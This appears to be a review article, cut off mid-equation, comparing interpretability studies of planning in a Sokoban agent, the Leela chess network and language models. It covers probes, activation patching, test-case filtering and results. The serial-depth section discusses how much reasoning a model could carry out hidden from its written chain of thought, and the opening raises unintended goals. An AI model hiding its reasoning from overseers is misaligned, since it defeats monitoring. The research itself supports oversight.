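# Detecting planning in recurrent game agents, chess networks and language models

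## What counts as planning, and the networks compared

Planning means choosing what to do now based on what one will do later. For much of the history of artificial intelligence, programmers wrote planning procedures by hand. A chess program, for example, generated lines of play, scored the position at the end of each and played the first move of the best one. A neural network has no such procedure written into it. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose millions or billions of weights come from training. If it plans, it must do so in its activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output.

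Since 2024 several groups of researchers have looked for plans inside neural networks, and they found the clearest ones in a small recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the chess network behind the engine Leela Chess Zero, the choice of a move can depend on the move the player will make after the opponent's reply. Results for large language models are more limited and mostly concern a single word that a model prepares some way ahead, such as the rhyme at the end of a line. Researchers don't yet know how far the methods that worked on game networks also work on language models. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, give one reason this matters. A network that pursues goals through internal reasoning may have acquired a goal its developers didn't intend, and understanding how it plans could help them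 notice and correct this.

The comparison is complicated because researchers use "planning" to mean different abilities, and because the networks differ in ways that make plans easier or harder to find.

### Definitions

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the most demanding definition of planning for game agents. It studies a reinforcement-learning agent, a network that learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent is *model-free*, meaning that its designers gave it no component for simulating the game. Earlier definitions of planning in this field assumed such a component. The game-playing system MuZero, for example, runs a handcrafted tree search over a learned model of its environment. Bush and colleagues dropped that assumption and required that the agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences,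 and let them influence what it does. Their definition doesn't specify how the agent makes its predictions. It covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes an agent that used a world model during training to improve its habits and afterwards simply acted on those habits.

Taufeeque and colleagues, who studied an agent of the same design, distinguish representing a plan from searching for one. They define a *plan* as a sequence of future actions, and say that a network *causally represents* a plan if it passes two tests. Let $z_t$ be the network's internal state at time $t$, $s_k$ a possible later state of the game, and $a_k$ the action the agent takes there. First, some simple model $m$, such as a linear classifier, must predict later actions from the present internal state, so that $a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$ on average for $k > t$. Second, when researchers change $z_t$ so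 that $m$ predicts a different plan, the agent's actions must change to match. *Search* requires a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value.

The distinction matters because the two teams reached conclusions that sound opposed. Bush and colleagues saw in their agent a "strong resemblance to parallelized bidirectional search". Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that theirs does not search explicitly. They had failed to decode a value for each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time did not track the number of positions that a conventional search algorithm had to examine. Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Both teams watched the decoded plan switch from one route to another. Such a revision is evidence of evaluation under the first definition, but it may be only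 the repair of a single plan under the second. The negative finding is also weak by itself, since the agent may represent value in a form that a linear probe misses, and Taufeeque and colleagues allow that it may search with a different heuristic.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) make a narrower claim about chess in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They argue that Leela represents future moves and that these representations affect the move it chooses now, which they call *look-ahead*. They tested this along one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines. They also do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, since a strong player can handle many positions by rules of thumb.

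In look-ahead, the representation of a later move influences the choice of the present one, along at least one line of play. Search also requires comparing several lines. An agent can have a causally represented plan without looking ahead. For example, it might recognise a familiar level, recall the whole solution and carry it out. A probe could decode its later moves, and editing the stored solution would change them, but those later moves had no influence on the choice of the first.

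A language model's "actions" are the tokens it writes, which are words or pieces of words. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into two stages and requires evidence of both. In *forward planning*, the model forms a representation of a goal token well before that token's position, and the representation later causes the model to write it. In *backward planning*, the model uses that representation to produce the tokens in between, so that they make the goal token more likely. In a rhyming couplet, forward planning would mean that the model already represents the second line's rhyme word when it reaches the end of the first line. Backward planning would mean that it words the second line to lead up to that rhyme.

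*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) turns much the same idea into a formal test. A feature inside the model must represent a specific later token at an early position in the text. When researchers subtract that feature and let the model continue from there, at least one token *before* the later one must change. Without this second condition, a model that stored a likely word for later use would count as planning even if the stored word had no effect on the tokens leading up to it.

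The smallest example of backward planning is the choice between *a* and *an*. To write *an* before *accountant*, a model needs some information about the noun before writing it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of the Qwen-3 family of models, treats this as simple backward planning. It considers and rejects the objection that a model might handle *an accountant* as one long word, which would leave nothing to plan. The objection still shows how small the difference can be between planning ahead and completing a familiar phrase. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) treats planning as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. It considers how far ahead the computation before an output reaches and how much that computation takes account of alternative continuations.

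In the game papers' terms, forward planning on its own resembles a causally represented plan, and backward planning resembles look-ahead, because a later word shapes earlier ones. Neither of the two-part definitions requires the model to compare several candidate words and choose the best. A language model could therefore satisfy both without meeting the second requirement of Bush and colleagues, evaluation. The word "backward" also has a different meaning in the work on Sokoban, where it describes the agent constructing a plan by extending a route from a target square back towards a box, rather than a model filling in the words before a rhyme.

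### Sokoban and the recurrent agent

Sokoban is a puzzle for one player on a grid of walls, floor, boxes and targets. At each step the player moves one square up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is behind it, in which case nothing moves. The player wins when every box is on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can never be moved again, and a box on a target at the mouth of a corridor may block access to everything behind it. Greedy play fails on such levels, so the game has long been a benchmark for planning. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

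Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both used Boxoban, a collection of computer-generated levels, each with four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight squares by eight. Its main training set has 900,000 levels. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. To encourage quick solutions, the agent also loses 0.1 points per step in Taufeeque et al.'s version and 0.01 in Bush et al.'s.

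The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. They suspected that it planned, partly because it solved more levels when given extra time at the start. The version under study, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs them three times for every step of the game.

At each game step, the network's encoder turns the picture of the board into a grid of the same height and width, with 32 numbers, or *channels*, for each square. The encoder is convolutional, which means it applies the same small filter at every square, so each result depends only on that square and its near neighbours. The encoded board then goes into a stack of three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a recurrent unit that carries an internal state from one update to the next, and learned gates control how much of the old state it keeps and how much new information it adds. In a ConvLSTM,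 this state is an $H \times W \times 32$ grid, so every square of the board has its own memory in each layer. Each layer takes in the encoded board, the output of the layer below and its own previous state.

One pass through all three layers is a *tick*. After each tick, the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer, and the network runs three ticks before it acts. A small fully connected network then uses the final grid to compute a score for each action and an estimate of future reward. Three-by-three filters carry information across the board slowly, so each layer also receives a summary of its own state over the whole grid. The state carries over between game steps, so the first tick of each step starts from the state left by the third tick of the previous step.

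The two teams trained separate networks, and the differences between them may matter when their numbers disagree. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network with 1.29 million parameters for about 2 billion steps of play. Its input was a $10 \times 10$ colour image with one pixel per square, including the outer wall. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on an $8 \times 8 \times 7$ array, in which seven indicators mark what each square contains. Their agent can also stand still, whereas the main agent of Taufeeque and colleagues has to move at every step. Both play well. The network of Taufeeque and colleagues solved 99.3% of the ordinary test levels, and that of Bush and colleagues solved 97.3%.

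A third study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), is less independent because it analyses the same network as the 2024 paper. It locates the network's plan in "path channels", whose activation on a square represents a future move from that square in a set direction. The study repeats its main findings on four further training runs. Its agreement with the 2024 paper is still about one network, whereas agreement with Bush and colleagues covers two networks trained separately on different inputs.

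### The chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure outside the network that uses it to explore lines of play. Jenner and colleagues studied only the policy network, which they call Leela. It takes in one position and computes a probability for every legal move. Leela plays well even without tree search. A bot that relies on a Leela policy network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess server Lichess, far above most amateurs.

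Leela is a transformer, the architecture that language models also use. A transformer holds one vector of activations for each position in its input, and its layers move information between positions by *attention*. For every pair of positions, each attention head computes how much information moves from one to the other. In Leela the positions are the 64 squares of the chessboard, and any two squares can attend to each other. Leela has 15 layers with 24 heads each, a vector of 768 numbers for every square, and 109 million parameters.

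Two features of the network's design help researchers look for moves inside it. The final score of a move depends on the vectors of just two squares, the one a piece leaves and the one it lands on. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network would also store information about *future* moves on the squares those moves involve. The input also contains some geometry of the game, since the code for each square lists the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

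Unlike the DRC, Leela was trained with supervised learning to match the results of tree searches that an earlier model ran as it played. It therefore did not have to discover good play from wins and losses. This training favours any internal mechanism that reproduces some of that search in a single pass, so finding look-ahead in Leela is weak evidence of how readily networks acquire it from other kinds of training. The original network also received the seven previous board states. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned it to play without them, so that they could alter a position without inventing a history for it.

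### Causal language models

In a causal language model, the transformer's positions are the tokens of a text, in order, and attention lets each token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. One run of the network from input to output, called a *forward pass*, produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. Activations from earlier positions stay available to later positions, but the only new input is the token just sampled. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then usually train it further on instructions, preferences or problems with checkable answers.

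In Sokoban, a researcher who wants to know where the network plans to push a box can look at the part of the hidden state that corresponds to the box's square. A language model has no board, so researchers have to guess where to look. They usually choose a token where a decision would be convenient, such as the line break before the second line of a couplet.

Text also has no single best continuation to check a plan against, whereas Sokoban levels and chess puzzles have known solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues computed optimal solutions for Sokoban levels with A*, a standard search algorithm that took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. Chess puzzles on Lichess come with the *principal variation*, the best sequence of moves for both sides. For text, researchers construct cases in which a constraint such as rhyme or grammar nearly dictates a later word. A network's plan does not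 always match the optimal solution. This is a small problem for the DRC, because researchers can let the game run and compare the decoded plan with what the agent did.

| | DRC(3,3) | Leela | Causal language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Sokoban board, as a 10×10 colour image or an 8×8×7 array | One chess position | The text so far |
| Where information sits | A grid in each layer, 32 channels per square | One vector per square in each layer | One vector per token in each layer |
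| Recurrence | Three ticks per game step; the state carries over to the next step | None | None within a forward pass; sampled tokens return as input |
| Training signal | Rewards for solving levels | Results of an earlier model's tree search | The next token of a text, usually followed by further training |
| Known best plan | Yes, from a conventional solver | Yes, for puzzles with one best line | No, apart from words under a constraint such as rhyme |

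### Serial depth

Some steps of a plan depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, where a second push moves a box depends on where the first push leaves it. A network's *serial depth* is the number of layer computations that must happen one after another before it produces an output. This limits the length of any chain of dependent steps that the network can carry out internally.

The DRC runs three layers on each of three ticks, which makes 9 layers per game step, not counting the few layers in the encoder and the output network. Because the state carries over between steps, the longest path through the network has $9k$ layers after $k$ game steps. The median solution length in the main training set is 30 steps, so the path reaches 270 layers by the last move. Researchers can also lengthen the path without advancing the game by adding *thinking steps*, on which the agent sees the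 same position again and the game ignores its actions. Five thinking steps add 15 ticks, or 45 layers, before the first real move.

Leela's depth is 15, for a forced recapture as much as for a deep sacrifice. Nothing passes from one position to the next.

A language model with $L$ layers can carry out a chain of at most $L$ layers before it outputs a token, even though attention to earlier positions looks like a kind of memory. A token's vector at layer $l$ depends on other tokens only through their vectors at layer $l-1$, so every path through the network moves up one layer at a time, however many tokens it crosses. A longer text therefore allows more parallel computation but not longer chains. The model can exceed this limit only by sampling a token, which is then fed back in at the first layer. A model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can carry out a chain of roughly $100L$ layers,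 provided that the chain passes through the written tokens. Only one token at a time is carried forward this way, whereas the DRC passes its entire grid of activations from one step to the next.

This difference underlies a recent attempt to measure how much reasoning a model could do out of sight. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation that a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps. The main example of such a step is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. They argue that a transformer has to route sufficiently long serial reasoning through that text (whether the text faithfully records the reasoning is a separate issue). In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield,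 Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for what counts as an interpretable step. On their measure, depth across open-weight models closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years.

The result depends heavily on whether people can read the intermediate steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares an ordinary language model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, with a related diffusion model, which produces text by revising a draft over many passes. The upper bound for the ordinary model is 21,235. For the diffusion model it is 608,016 if the intermediate drafts are treated as unreadable, nearly 29 times the ordinary model's bound, and 23,571 if they are treated as readable. These bounds count operations much smaller than whole layers, so they can't be compared with the 9 and 15 above. By the same reasoning, almost all of the DRC's depth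 is opaque, at least until someone finds a way to decode its hidden state.

Depth alone is weak evidence of which networks plan. Many language models have more than 9 layers, and more than Leela's 15, so a single forward pass has room for some look-ahead. But layers are not equivalent across architectures. A ConvLSTM layer works mainly on neighbouring squares, while an attention layer can connect any two positions it has access to. Having many layers also only makes a long computation possible, and experiments on the network's activations are needed to determine whether it performs one.

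### Tools for looking inside

Most of those experiments use one of five tools. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict a chosen fact, such as the direction in which the next box will leave a given square. For each possible answer $k$, the probe multiplies the activation vector $g$ by a learned weight vector $w_k$, and it predicts the answer with the largest product. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so high accuracy suggests that the information was already in the activations in a simple form. High accuracy does not show whether the network uses that information.

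*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the network on two inputs, typically an original and a slightly altered version, and replace one activation in the first run with the corresponding activation from the second. If the output changes, it depends on information carried by that activation. Patching can only reveal information that differs between the two inputs, so the choice of alteration matters.

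*Ablation* is a cruder method in which researchers set an activation, a connection or an attention weight to zero or another neutral value and see what the network can no longer do. *Steering* adds a vector to the activations to push the network towards a chosen representation. Bush and colleagues took their steering vectors from the probes. To make the agent represent a push to the right on some square, they replaced that square's activations $g$ with $g + w_{\text{right}}$ and checked whether the box moved right.

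The fifth tool, the *logit lens*, passes activations from an intermediate layer directly to the network's output head to show what the network would output if it stopped there. It suits language models because researchers are looking for a word, and the output head ranks words. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies the same projection to features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many components that are easier to interpret individually. In the DRC, the logit lens would rank only the next action, so it is poorly suited to reading a 30-step route.

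In language models, as in game agents, finding information does not show that the model uses it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied probes and patching to rhyming couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes at the end of the first line could decode information about the coming rhyme. Patching showed that, of the models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at that point, while the others continued to rely on the rhyme word in the first line.

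## Choosing test cases in which planning can be told from guessing

A high score is poor evidence that a network plans, because a rule of thumb often picks the same move as planning would. In chess, for example, a knight fork attacks two pieces at once. A network could play forks because that arrangement usually wins material, without representing any later move.

Sokoban scores don't show whether a network is planning either. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several networks on the same levels. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the ordinary test levels, but a large ResNet (a deep convolutional network) solved 96% and a plain convolutional network 92%. Three networks with a built-in planning procedure did worse, at 84%, 57% and 56%. The large ResNet may also plan, and Bush and colleagues report some evidence that their own ResNet does, but a test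 score isn't enough to tell.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, asking whether an agent copes with new levels, learns from little data and solves more levels when it has more time. They thought a definition based on inner workings might wrongly exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Bush and colleagues object that complex heuristics could produce the same behaviour. Telling whether a network plans or uses heuristics therefore requires test cases where heuristics are likely to fail.

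### Filtering with a weaker network

Jenner and colleagues found such cases with a second, weaker chess network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which a single move wins and the principal variation has at least three moves. They discarded a puzzle if Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation, so every move the player has to find is hard. They also discarded it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third move is only predictable if the second is fairly obvious. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

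Lichess also publishes difficulty ratings based on human attempts, but the team wanted puzzles that are hard for neural networks, which may not be the ones people find hard. They chose the filter's thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on the results of later experiments. If they had adjusted the thresholds until the effects looked large, they would have been selecting puzzles to support their conclusion.

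The weaker network is an imperfect stand-in for a player that uses only heuristics. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it may simply have learned more patterns, including some that fit these puzzles. The filter makes look-ahead more likely on the puzzles that remain, but it cannot show that look-ahead occurs.

The filter also changed the mix of puzzles in the set. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the first move and the opponent's reply land on the same square, compared with 47% before filtering. Many of these are sacrifices. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it there, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The weaker network may be especially bad at sacrifices, which would explain why so many passed the filter. The effects that Jenner and colleagues measured were generally much stronger on puzzles where both moves land on the same square, so an average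 over the whole set mostly reflects one type of tactic.

The team kept only the puzzles that Leela solves because, when Leela gets a puzzle wrong, there is no reason to expect it to represent the best line, and nobody knows which other line to look for. But this removes every case in which Leela looked ahead and miscalculated. The results therefore can't show how reliable its look-ahead is, or how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

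The harder Boxoban levels came from a similar procedure. The repository *boxoban levels* divides the puzzles into unfiltered, medium and hard sets. Besides training levels, the unfiltered set contains 100,000 validation levels and 1,000 test levels. Guez and colleagues made the other two sets by removing levels that an agent could solve, using progressively better-trained DRC networks. The hard set has 3,332 levels, according to DeepMind's *An investigation of model-free planning*, a web page that accompanies the paper. Because the filter used the same kind of network that researchers later studied, the hard set may over-represent levels that are difficult for DRCs in particular. The filter was also applied to whole levels, whereas the chess filter checked each of the player's moves, so a level could pass because of one difficult push among thirty easy ones.

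### Corrupted positions

If the original and altered positions in activation patching differ too much, many activations will differ too, and patching won't isolate those involved in look-ahead. If the change makes the best move bad for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece would land, patching will mostly show how the network handles simple threats.

Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for small changes whose importance the weaker network would miss. For each puzzle they generated a few hundred legal alternatives, each made by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square. They then applied three filters:

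1. Leela's probability for the original best move must fall below 10%.
2. The weaker network's log odds for that move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, must not fall by more than 0.2. A fall of 0.2 takes a probability of 10% to about 8.3%.
3. The position must not become much better for the player according to Leela's own evaluation, since the old move might then look bad only because a brilliant new one had appeared.

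From the alternatives that passed, they chose the one that least changed the weaker network's probabilities across all moves. The weaker network's move probabilities are therefore nearly the same for both positions in the resulting pair, but Leela chooses a different move in each.

The only property of chess that the method requires is a supply of small legal changes. For text, a researcher could replace single words and keep the replacements that change a large model's output but not a small one's. Clean replacements would probably be harder to find, because a new word can change a sentence's topic and tone as well as the fact of interest.

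### Levels with two routes

Difficult levels are useful for finding plans but less suitable for testing them, because an edit to the network's activations may just make the agent fail. Bush and colleagues built simple levels that can be solved in two ways. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, which the agent can reach by a short or a long path. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route in both types of level. If researchers edit its plan and it then solves the level by the long route, the edit has redirected the agent and not just disrupted its play.

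The 200 levels of each type were made by rotating and reflecting 25 original designs. They are not independent tests, because a quirk in one design appears in eight levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues objected that toy levels mostly do not require long-term planning, and ran their own tests on the hard Boxoban set, which an agent can't solve greedily. The objection applies to Bush and colleagues' editing experiments, but they trained and tested their probes on ordinary unfiltered levels. A successful edit is easy to recognise on a two-route level because the alternative plan is known. Trying the same edit on a hard level shows whether it works where the agent needs a plan.

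### Text in which a later word constrains earlier ones

For language models, researchers look for a later word that affects the model's choice of the words before it. Many predictable words have no such effect. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may already represent *Austin* when it reads *Texas*, and removing that representation may stop it from writing *Austin*. But it would write *is* either way, so the example can't show backward planning.

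The choice between *a* and *an* is a better test, but only the cases that require *an* are informative. *A* is far more common in English, and the two smallest models in that study, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose it. They were therefore right whenever the noun began with a consonant, without any planning. For this reason, the study reports results for the two articles separately. A companion task uses sums. For example, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with *is*, because the answer is 1. Researchers can test separately whether a model can do the arithmetic. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so poor arithmetic does not explain their mistakes.

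Rhyming couplets allow a longer gap between the plan and the planned word, but a correct rhyme, like a solved Sokoban level, doesn't prove that the model planned. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model could choose *rabbit* at the line break and write towards it, or it could write most of the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word. It could also repeat a memorised poem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reduced this risk by having a model write 985 new first lines on 43 topics.

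*What's the plan?* uses a design similar to the two-route levels. It pairs nouns that take different articles, such as *eye* and *heart*, and includes neutral questions that either noun could answer. It also pairs ten rhyme families, with 105 first lines for each. Researchers can try to push the model from one answer or rhyme to the other and check whether the words leading up to it also change.

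### Planning or improvisation

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses its feature-subtraction test to sort individual cases, working back from the finished output. It tests features whose projection through the output head ranks a later token highly. A case counts as *planning* if subtracting such a feature changes the next token and at least one other token before the later one, and makes the later token disappear. It counts as *improvisation* if the feature has an effect only at the position just before the later token.

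The study applied this to the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B on short Python exercises. In one, the model sorts a list of pairs by their second element by writing `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the 1 means the second element because Python counts from zero. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. This can be read as evidence that the model wrote the comma because it was going to write the 1.

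Many cases can't be labelled as either planning or improvisation. Sometimes the later token is already in the prompt, so the model may only be attending to it there. Sometimes the subtraction ruins the output, as when the model repeated "the" over and over. The study labelled only 24 of 60 exercises, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, so the split doesn't measure how often the model plans on coding tasks.

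The criterion can also produce false positives and false negatives. In the sorting example, once the model has closed the bracket, there is no place left for the 1, so its disappearance adds little evidence that the feature was about "1". That claim then depends on the output-head projection, and the study found features for which only one of the top ten tokens was relevant. If a model stores a plan at several positions, removing one copy may change nothing, and the test will miss the plan.

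A comparison with a weaker model gives some independent support for the labels. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 60 exercises. The base version, without this further training, solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea behind the chess filter, that cases a weaker model fails are more likely to involve planning. This comparison is the easiest part of the chess design to apply to other kinds of model, because it needs only two models of different ability and a way to score their answers, not recurrence or a board.

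Studying only programs that worked would also have hidden a competing plan in the base model. In an exercise on tetrahedral numbers, the model had features for a token in the correct formula and for a token in a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong one. Suppressing the wrong token's features made the model write the correct one.

### Where the labels come from

To train a probe or score an edit, researchers need to know what the network was going to do. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues waited until the episode had ended, since only then could they label each square with the direction from which the agent would next enter it, or the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They used "never" where neither happened again.

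The chess labels come from the principal variation, so they describe the moves Leela plans only if Leela would choose the same ones. This is another reason the team had to discard the puzzles Leela got wrong.

Language models can also be left to finish their text, but the same prompt can lead to different text each time. *Rabbit* and *habit* both complete the carrot couplet. If the model hasn't selected one by the line break, even a perfect probe will often fail to predict which one it writes, and the error will look like the absence of a plan. Ma and Rui use the rhyme the model wrote as the label, and count a position as a candidate site for planning only if a probe does substantially better there than elsewhere. *What's the plan?* samples 50 continuations of each test prompt and records how often the last word belongs to the expected rhyme family. A rhyme family is a safer label than a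 single word because a model may select a sound before it selects a word.

The same study scores the words before the rhyme without needing a correct answer. It shows the model a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", without the first line or the final word, and asks it to fill the gap. If the model had built the line to lead up to its rhyme, it should find a word from the same rhyme family more often than chance. Topic could produce part of this effect, since the first line here ended in *brick* and a line about an old house might suggest *brick* again even if the model had not planned a rhyme. The study therefore also compares lines written after the same first line but steered towards another rhyme, which largely keeps the original topic.

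Taking labels from a known best line works for text only in tightly constrained cases such as *an accountant*. Tests can check code automatically, so code seems more promising, but any program that gives the right results will pass. In the tetrahedral-number exercise, a correct loop would pass and so would the closed formula, so researchers can't use the test to determine which token the model should have been planning to write.

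## Decoding future moves and words from activations

Researchers can record what a network does and train a probe to predict it from the network's earlier activations. The probe's score is hard to interpret because parts of the future are easy to predict without any plan. In Sokoban, the agent will never push a box off most squares of the board, and a recipe that begins with flour and butter will probably mention an oven. The score is evidence of a plan only if the probe clearly outperforms a predictor that uses the network's input but not its activations.

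### One small probe for every square

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the two labels they had given each square, the *agent approach direction* (from which the agent next enters it) and the *box push direction* (in which the agent next pushes a box off it). Each label has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. They chose these labels because they expected the network to store any plan square by square, since what happens on a square in Sokoban depends on the squares next to it and the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board.

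The probe for a square uses only the 32 activations on that square in one layer, after the third tick. It has one weight per activation for each of the five answers, or 160 in total. The same weights apply to every square, so they must detect "a box will leave this square to the left" in the same way anywhere on the board. Sharing the weights also means that every square at every step provides a training example. The team ran the agent for 3,000 episodes, or 106,600 game steps, which gave about 6.8 million examples at 64 squares per step. They tested the probes on 1,000 further episodes, using levels from a separate set.

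The answer for most squares is "never", which makes accuracy a misleading measure. Suppose that the agent will still push boxes off 6 of the 64 squares, at least one in each direction, and never off the other 58. A probe that always answers "never" is right on 58 squares, so its accuracy is 91%, although it has found nothing. The F1 score exposes this. For each class, *precision* $P$ is the share of the probe's answers of that class that are correct, *recall* $R$ is the share of the squares in that class that it finds, and

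$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For "never", the probe has a precision of $58/64 \approx 0.906$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.95. For each of the four directions, its F1 is 0. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores over the classes, which here is $0.95/5 = 0.19$. Rare classes count as much as common ones, so a probe must find the pushes to score well.

For comparison, the team trained the same kind of probe on the raw board the network takes as input. The table gives macro F1 scores, each the average of the five class scores the team reports. A 1×1 probe uses one square, and a 3×3 probe also uses the eight squares around it.

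| Predicted fact | Probe size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The 1×1 baseline scores only slightly more than a probe that always predicts "never". It is easy to beat because an empty square looks the same whether or not a box will later cross it, while the agent's activations on one square already combine information from across the board. The 3×3 baseline is fairer and does about twice as well, but it still falls far short of the probes on the agent. Training results also suggest that the agent learned these representations. When the team trained new probes on earlier versions of the agent, most of the rise in scores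 came early in training. If the architecture alone made the future readable by mixing information from different squares, the scores would have been high from the start.

Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores its plan for each square in the activations at that square, because widening the probe improves its score much less on activations than on the raw board. But in layer 3, the 3×3 probe still roughly halves the gap between the box score and a perfect 1, so neighbouring squares do hold some extra information.

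A probe can score well on single squares and still miss part of a route. In layer 2, the 1×1 probe finds about 92% of the squares from which the agent will push a box in a given direction. If its errors were independent, it would decode a route of ten pushes without a gap only 43% of the time ($0.92^{10}$). The decoded plans mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets, but Bush and colleagues note that they often have flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route.

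Probes for the direction in which the agent will leave a square did moderately worse than probes for the direction of its approach. This fits the rules of the game, because the agent pushes a box by stepping onto the box's square, so the approach determines the push. The team also tested whether the network stores its plan as an ordered list of actions, by training a separate probe to predict each of the agent's next 10 actions. Each of these probes used a layer's whole grid of activations and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the 1×1 probe, yet they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The DRC seems to represent which way a box will leave a square without representing when. A researcher who had tested only for a list of actions might have concluded that the network had hardly any plan.

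### Fifty steps ahead on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own DRC. Each probe used 192 activations per square, taken from all three layers and both parts of the LSTM's state. They used hard Boxoban levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The probe for box directions reached an F1 of 86.4%, and the probe for agent directions reached 72.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, because Taufeeque and colleagues used harder levels and calculated F1 from the pooled predictions for all classes instead of averaging the class scores.

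The box-direction probe also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is longer than the median training level takes to solve. This figure covers only moves the agent made, so it seems to leave out pushes that the probe predicted but the agent never made, which F1 penalises. Moves 50 steps away also occur only in long episodes. The team left out the first five steps, so the result describes a plan that has had time to settle, which may differ from the plan behind the agent's first few moves.

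Other facts about the agent's future were harder to decode. A probe for which target would receive the next box scored 54.3%. A probe for whether the agent was walking in a circle scored 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. These failures make the successes more informative, because they show that a linear probe can't decode every property from this network.

The same team probed two simpler networks on medium levels. DRC(1,1) has a single recurrent layer that runs once per game step. A probe of it predicted box directions with an F1 of 72.3% and did worse on distant moves. A probe of a ResNet, which has no recurrence, reached 84.5%. The ResNet computes its plan from scratch at every step, and the probe's score rises from the early to the middle layers. A network therefore doesn't need recurrence to hold a plan that a probe can decode. But the ResNet still processes the board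 as a grid, so this result doesn't show whether the grid is necessary.

Researchers can also read the DRC's plan from its path channels, without training a probe.

### The third move in chess

For Leela, Jenner and colleagues asked which of the 64 squares the player's piece would land on after the opponent's reply. This is the target square of the third move, $t_3$. They gave the probe the target square of the first move, $t_1$, which they could read from Leela's output. For each candidate square $y$, the probe compares the activations on $y$ with those on $t_1$:

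$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h_y^L)^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}^L + c\right)$$

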